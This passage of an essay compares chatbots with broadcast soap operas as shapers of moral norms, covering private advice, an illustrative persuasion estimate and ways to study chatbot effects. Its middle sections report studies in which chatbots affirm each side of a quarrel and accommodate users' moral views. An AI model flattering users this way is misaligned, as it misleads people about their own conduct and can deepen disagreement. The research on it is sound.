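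Globo novelas showed viewers attractive people living in small families for months, so no character needed to argue for having fewer children. A chatbot mostly gives reasons and advice. Its users don't see a character hesitate, choose and live with the result, which is how Sabido's transitional characters are supposed to teach. But the advice concerns the user's own life. A woman afraid to mention contraception to her husband could rehearse the conversation with a chatbot and ask what to do if he refuses. Bandura's theory suggests that such practice could build her confidence, perhaps more than a radio character could, though that would need testing.

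Fondness for a gay character can improve a viewer's opinion of gay people, but a chatbot doesn't belong to a minority, so liking it gives nobody a reason to think better of one. Fondness could make people readier to follow a chatbot's advice, but Altman is sceptical that people will care much about machines, writing that they are "hard-wired to care about other people and what they think and do". If he is right, a chatbot's own approval matters less than what it tells users about other people's approval. Landes and colleagues' results suggest otherwise for small dilemmas, since their participants trusted a philosopher more than ChatGPT but followed advice from both equally.

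### Private conversations and public behaviour

Users of a chatbot do not know what it has told their neighbours, so their conversations create no common knowledge. This matters most when people have to act together. In the earlier example of a village with an unpopular official, a villager objects only if they think the chance that others will join in is above two-thirds. Suppose each villager privately asks a chatbot and learns that most people in such villages disapprove. If this raises everyone's estimate of that chance from 50% to 60%, nobody will object. Hearing the same thing together over a loudspeaker might have raised the estimate past two-thirds.

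Many norms, however, govern things that one person or household can do alone. A woman can take a job, leave a husband or stop at two children without waiting for the rest of the village, and the neighbours will see it. The young Saudi husbands behaved differently after learning privately what other men thought. If private advice led three more couples in a hundred to separate, their friends would notice and might revise their idea of what is normal, without knowing that a chatbot was involved. A broadcast can change expectations and behaviour at the same time, but private conversations would have to change behaviour first, so the norm would probably move more slowly. Choices that nobody sees, such as an HIV test, would not spread this way.

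Privacy may also help a chatbot reach people whom a broadcast couldn't. In a village where women watch television at a neighbour's house, a woman may not want to seem too interested in a story about divorce, but she can ask a chatbot about it without anyone knowing.

There is some evidence that private use of chatbots affects what people do in public. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) estimates how much ChatGPT's release changed people's spoken use of words that the chatbot uses unusually often. Picking up a word is a much smaller change than adopting a norm, but people who had never used the chatbot could pick up the word from those who had.

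### When the chatbot agrees with everyone

A chatbot can return each user's own view, whereas broadcasters sent the same view to everybody. Klem and Peters (2026) tested for this in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, using 1,000 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the forum had decided that the original writer was not. Klem and Peters paired each story with a version told by the other party. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that a parent went out for drinks without making dinner, and the parent asks about going out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers".

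Klem and Peters asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for a bare verdict on each version and counted the pairs in which a model cleared both people. DeepSeek did so in 43% of pairs on its public website and in 82.3% through the programming interface that software developers use. DeepSeek's higher rate through the interface was an exception. Across the four kinds of sycophancy in the study, which included softening criticism and accepting the user's account of events, the public versions of the chatbots were generally more sycophantic, with odds of a sycophantic reply up to 7.56 times as high. A review they cite found that 96% of 113 earlier studies relied mainly on programming interfaces, so researchers may have underestimated how much sycophancy ordinary users get.

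A friend who hears only one side of a quarrel may also be too kind, and a model that must give a verdict without explanation can't say it needs to hear the other side. The study also measured only the replies and not their effect on people. But if such replies do strengthen people's views, their effect would be very different from a broadcast's. Suppose half a country rates the acceptability of divorce at 30 on a 100-point scale and the other half rates it at 70.

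| | Lower half | Upper half | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| A serial moves everyone up by 5 | 35 | 75 | 55 | 40 |
| A chatbot strengthens each side's view by 5 | 25 | 75 | 50 | 50 |

The chatbot would leave the average unchanged but do more than the serial to weaken the norm as a shared rule, because people would agree less about what the norm requires.

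*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested models on moral dilemmas and found that they accommodate views near their own but stop beyond a certain distance, which varies by model. Such a chatbot would affirm users on both sides of a moderate disagreement but push back against extreme views, so it might entrench moderate divisions while drawing people with extreme views toward the centre. This accommodation could get worse over repeated conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes flattering a user from adopting the user's viewpoint, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations has more information about the viewpoint it might adopt.

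Altman told Carlson about two conflicting aims for ChatGPT. He wants it to reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, which would bring the majority's opinions to people who seldom encounter them, much as cable brought city life to Indian villages. But he also thinks users should be allowed to "have a problem with gay people", and that ChatGPT shouldn't tell them they are wrong, though it could suggest another way of looking at it. A chatbot that followed the second aim would probably do less to reduce prejudice than *Will & Grace*, which made no such allowance for viewers who disapproved of gay people. It would also be less likely to provoke a backlash like the one that followed new telenovelas with gay characters in Latin America.

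### Who starts the exchange, and who answers back

Altman also told Carlson that chatbots "don't do anything unless you ask". Globo's viewers in small towns hadn't asked about family size, but they saw small families in shows they watched for the story. People who have never questioned a norm are unlikely to ask a chatbot about it, so a chatbot may have the least influence on the people whom broadcasts changed most.

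*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) describes an experiment in which Chen and Yang randomly gave Chinese internet users tools for getting round censorship. Access alone did not make users want more uncensored information. Users' knowledge and political beliefs changed when Chen and Yang also encouraged them to use that access.

People who ask a chatbot for advice may be easier to influence, because someone who asks whether to leave a partner probably hasn't decided. Some users will also encounter moral views they didn't ask for, such as in a draft of a wedding speech or a letter to a child's school.

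Competition should weaken a chatbot's influence, as it did for broadcasters in Russia and Poland. Users can try another chatbot, search the web, talk to a friend, or ask for the other side of the argument. But Prat's attention shares are based on the assumption that a second source can correct the bias of the first. If rival companies train their models on similar text with similar methods, a person who consults two chatbots may hear the same view twice. A single chatbot may not be balanced either. Anthropic lets businesses that build products on Claude turn off its default of presenting balanced views, for uses such as debate practice.

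### Is broadcasting the wrong comparison?

A sceptic could argue that broadcasting is a misleading analogy, because a chatbot has no schedule, plot or audience and answers questions that its users choose. Altman calls ChatGPT "a technological tool for people" and denies that it will make their moral decisions for them. OpenAI writes that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", and that it prefers to leave people their freedom. On this view, ChatGPT resembles a telephone or a library. Anthropic compares trust in AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia. If these comparisons hold, evidence on how people take advice would be more relevant than evidence about Globo.

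The cases that depended on people watching or listening together are a poor guide to private conversations with a chatbot. But control over a chatbot is at least as concentrated as control over a television network, even though its audience is far more divided. A chatbot company can retrain its model and change the answers for all its users within days, whereas a telephone company can't change what a billion callers hear, and doctors trained in different places disagree with one another. OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise its objectivity on purpose, which it would have no reason to promise if it couldn't do so. It also concedes that its models don't yet fully behave as intended, so a bias could arise without anyone choosing it.

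### An illustrative calculation

How many people could a chatbot move on one moral question? A simple estimate multiplies four numbers:

people moved = U × s × (1 − y0) × f

where U is the number of users, s the share who meet a particular moral stance in its replies, y0 the share who already agree, and f the persuasion rate. The table sets U at 1.2 billion. The other inputs are invented for illustration, apart from the 6%, which borrows the share of Claude users who asked for personal guidance.

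| Assumption | Meet the stance (s) | Not already convinced (1 − y0) | Persuasion rate (f) | People moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 50% | 5% | 300,000 |
| The subject rarely comes up | 0.1% | 50% | 5% | 30,000 |
| The stance colours all personal advice | 6% | 50% | 5% | 1.8 million |
| Most users already agree | 1% | 10% | 5% | 60,000 |
| Weak persuasion | 1% | 50% | 1% | 60,000 |
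| Strong persuasion | 1% | 50% | 10% | 600,000 |
| Rare subject, weak persuasion | 0.1% | 50% | 1% | 6,000 |
| Stance in all advice, strong persuasion | 6% | 50% | 10% | 3.6 million |

The answer ranges from 6,000 to 3.6 million, even though the inputs aren't extreme. The 10% persuasion rate is a little above the 8.1% for the family planning campaign in Burkina Faso, and Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact was zero.

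The share of users who encounter the chatbot's stance is the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on what counts as a stance. Few users ask whether cousins should marry. But a chatbot that treats family decisions as matters of personal preference rather than duty could do so in almost all its advice about relatives, and the company and its users might not think of this as a moral position.

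Other adjustments shrink the result. If only 14% of the change lasted for months, as with the policy opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the starting case would fall from 300,000 people to 42,000. If the chatbot instead took the opposite stance in 40% of the conversations, 180,000 people would change their minds in one direction and 120,000 in the other, a net shift of 60,000. The formula leaves out people who change because their friends did, and including them would raise the total.

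Even in the starting case, the 300,000 people are one user in 4,000, too few for any opinion survey to detect. If they were all young couples in one small country, they would be easy to find and far more likely to affect a norm.

### Finding a comparison group

Most of the world got ChatGPT at about the same time, in November 2022, so researchers can compare only heavier and lighter users, as they had to with *16 and Pregnant*. Countries that blocked it, such as China and North Korea, are poor comparisons because they differ from the rest in too many other ways, and China has popular chatbots of its own.

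Italy was briefly an exception. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, from an average of 2.4%, and then recovered. Total activity didn't fall significantly, either for them or for Italians who listed no organisation.

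The ban was also easy to get round. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) estimates that, on its first working day, the ban raised Italian search interest in VPNs, which disguise a user's location, by 52.2 points on Google's relative scale. The people who relied most on ChatGPT were probably the quickest to regain access, so comparing Italy with its neighbours would understate the chatbot's effects.

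The ban has another weakness as a way to study norms. *Beyond Code* (2025) measured its effects on software developers both when it began and when it ended, with France and Portugal as the comparison. If ChatGPT affects how much people produce, the two effects should run in opposite directions. But people who have changed their minds about marriage won't change them back because ChatGPT is unavailable for a month, so this check would reveal little about norms.

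Outages are shorter still. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) took outage dates from OpenAI's status page and measured how many seconds of each outage overlapped with the time a student spent on a question. This method works for studying grades on a single exercise. An outage might also show whether people ask a friend for advice when the chatbot is unavailable, but it is much too brief to change what a community expects.

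Staggered releases are more promising. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), a study of a coding tool made by Anthropic, lists regional launches of a free version, price changes and eligibility cut-offs as variation that would allow firmer conclusions about cause. A company could introduce a memory feature, or a new way of answering moral questions, in some regions a year before others. Researchers would need to know how it chose the regions, because starting where demand is strongest would create the same problem that arose when cable entrepreneurs wired the richest Indian villages first.

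Where everyone has access, researchers can sometimes compare topics instead of people. The study of spoken language compared words ChatGPT favours with words that it neither favours nor avoids and that people had used in similar ways before its release. Researchers could also compare attitudes on topics that users often raise with attitudes on topics they rarely raise. This method assumes that the release did not affect the comparison group. For this reason, the study excludes each word's closest synonyms from the comparison, and it acknowledges that ChatGPT may have changed language in general. Attitudes are harder to isolate than words, because someone who changes their mind about divorce may also change it about cohabitation.

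Randomised access would give the clearest answer, but researchers would have to assign whole workplaces, schools or villages rather than individuals, and ask people what they think others there approve of. If half the employees in an office used one version of a chatbot and half another, they would still see the same colleagues, and any change in what the office considers normal would appear in both groups. Assigning whole groups is expensive because colleagues influence one another's answers, as members of Paluck's listening groups did in Rwanda, so the trial would need many groups. Participants would also have to consent to receiving moral advice that might differ from what people elsewhere receive. Outside researchers could pay for subscriptions and add their own instructions to an existing chatbot, but only the company could vary the defaults that its ordinary users get.
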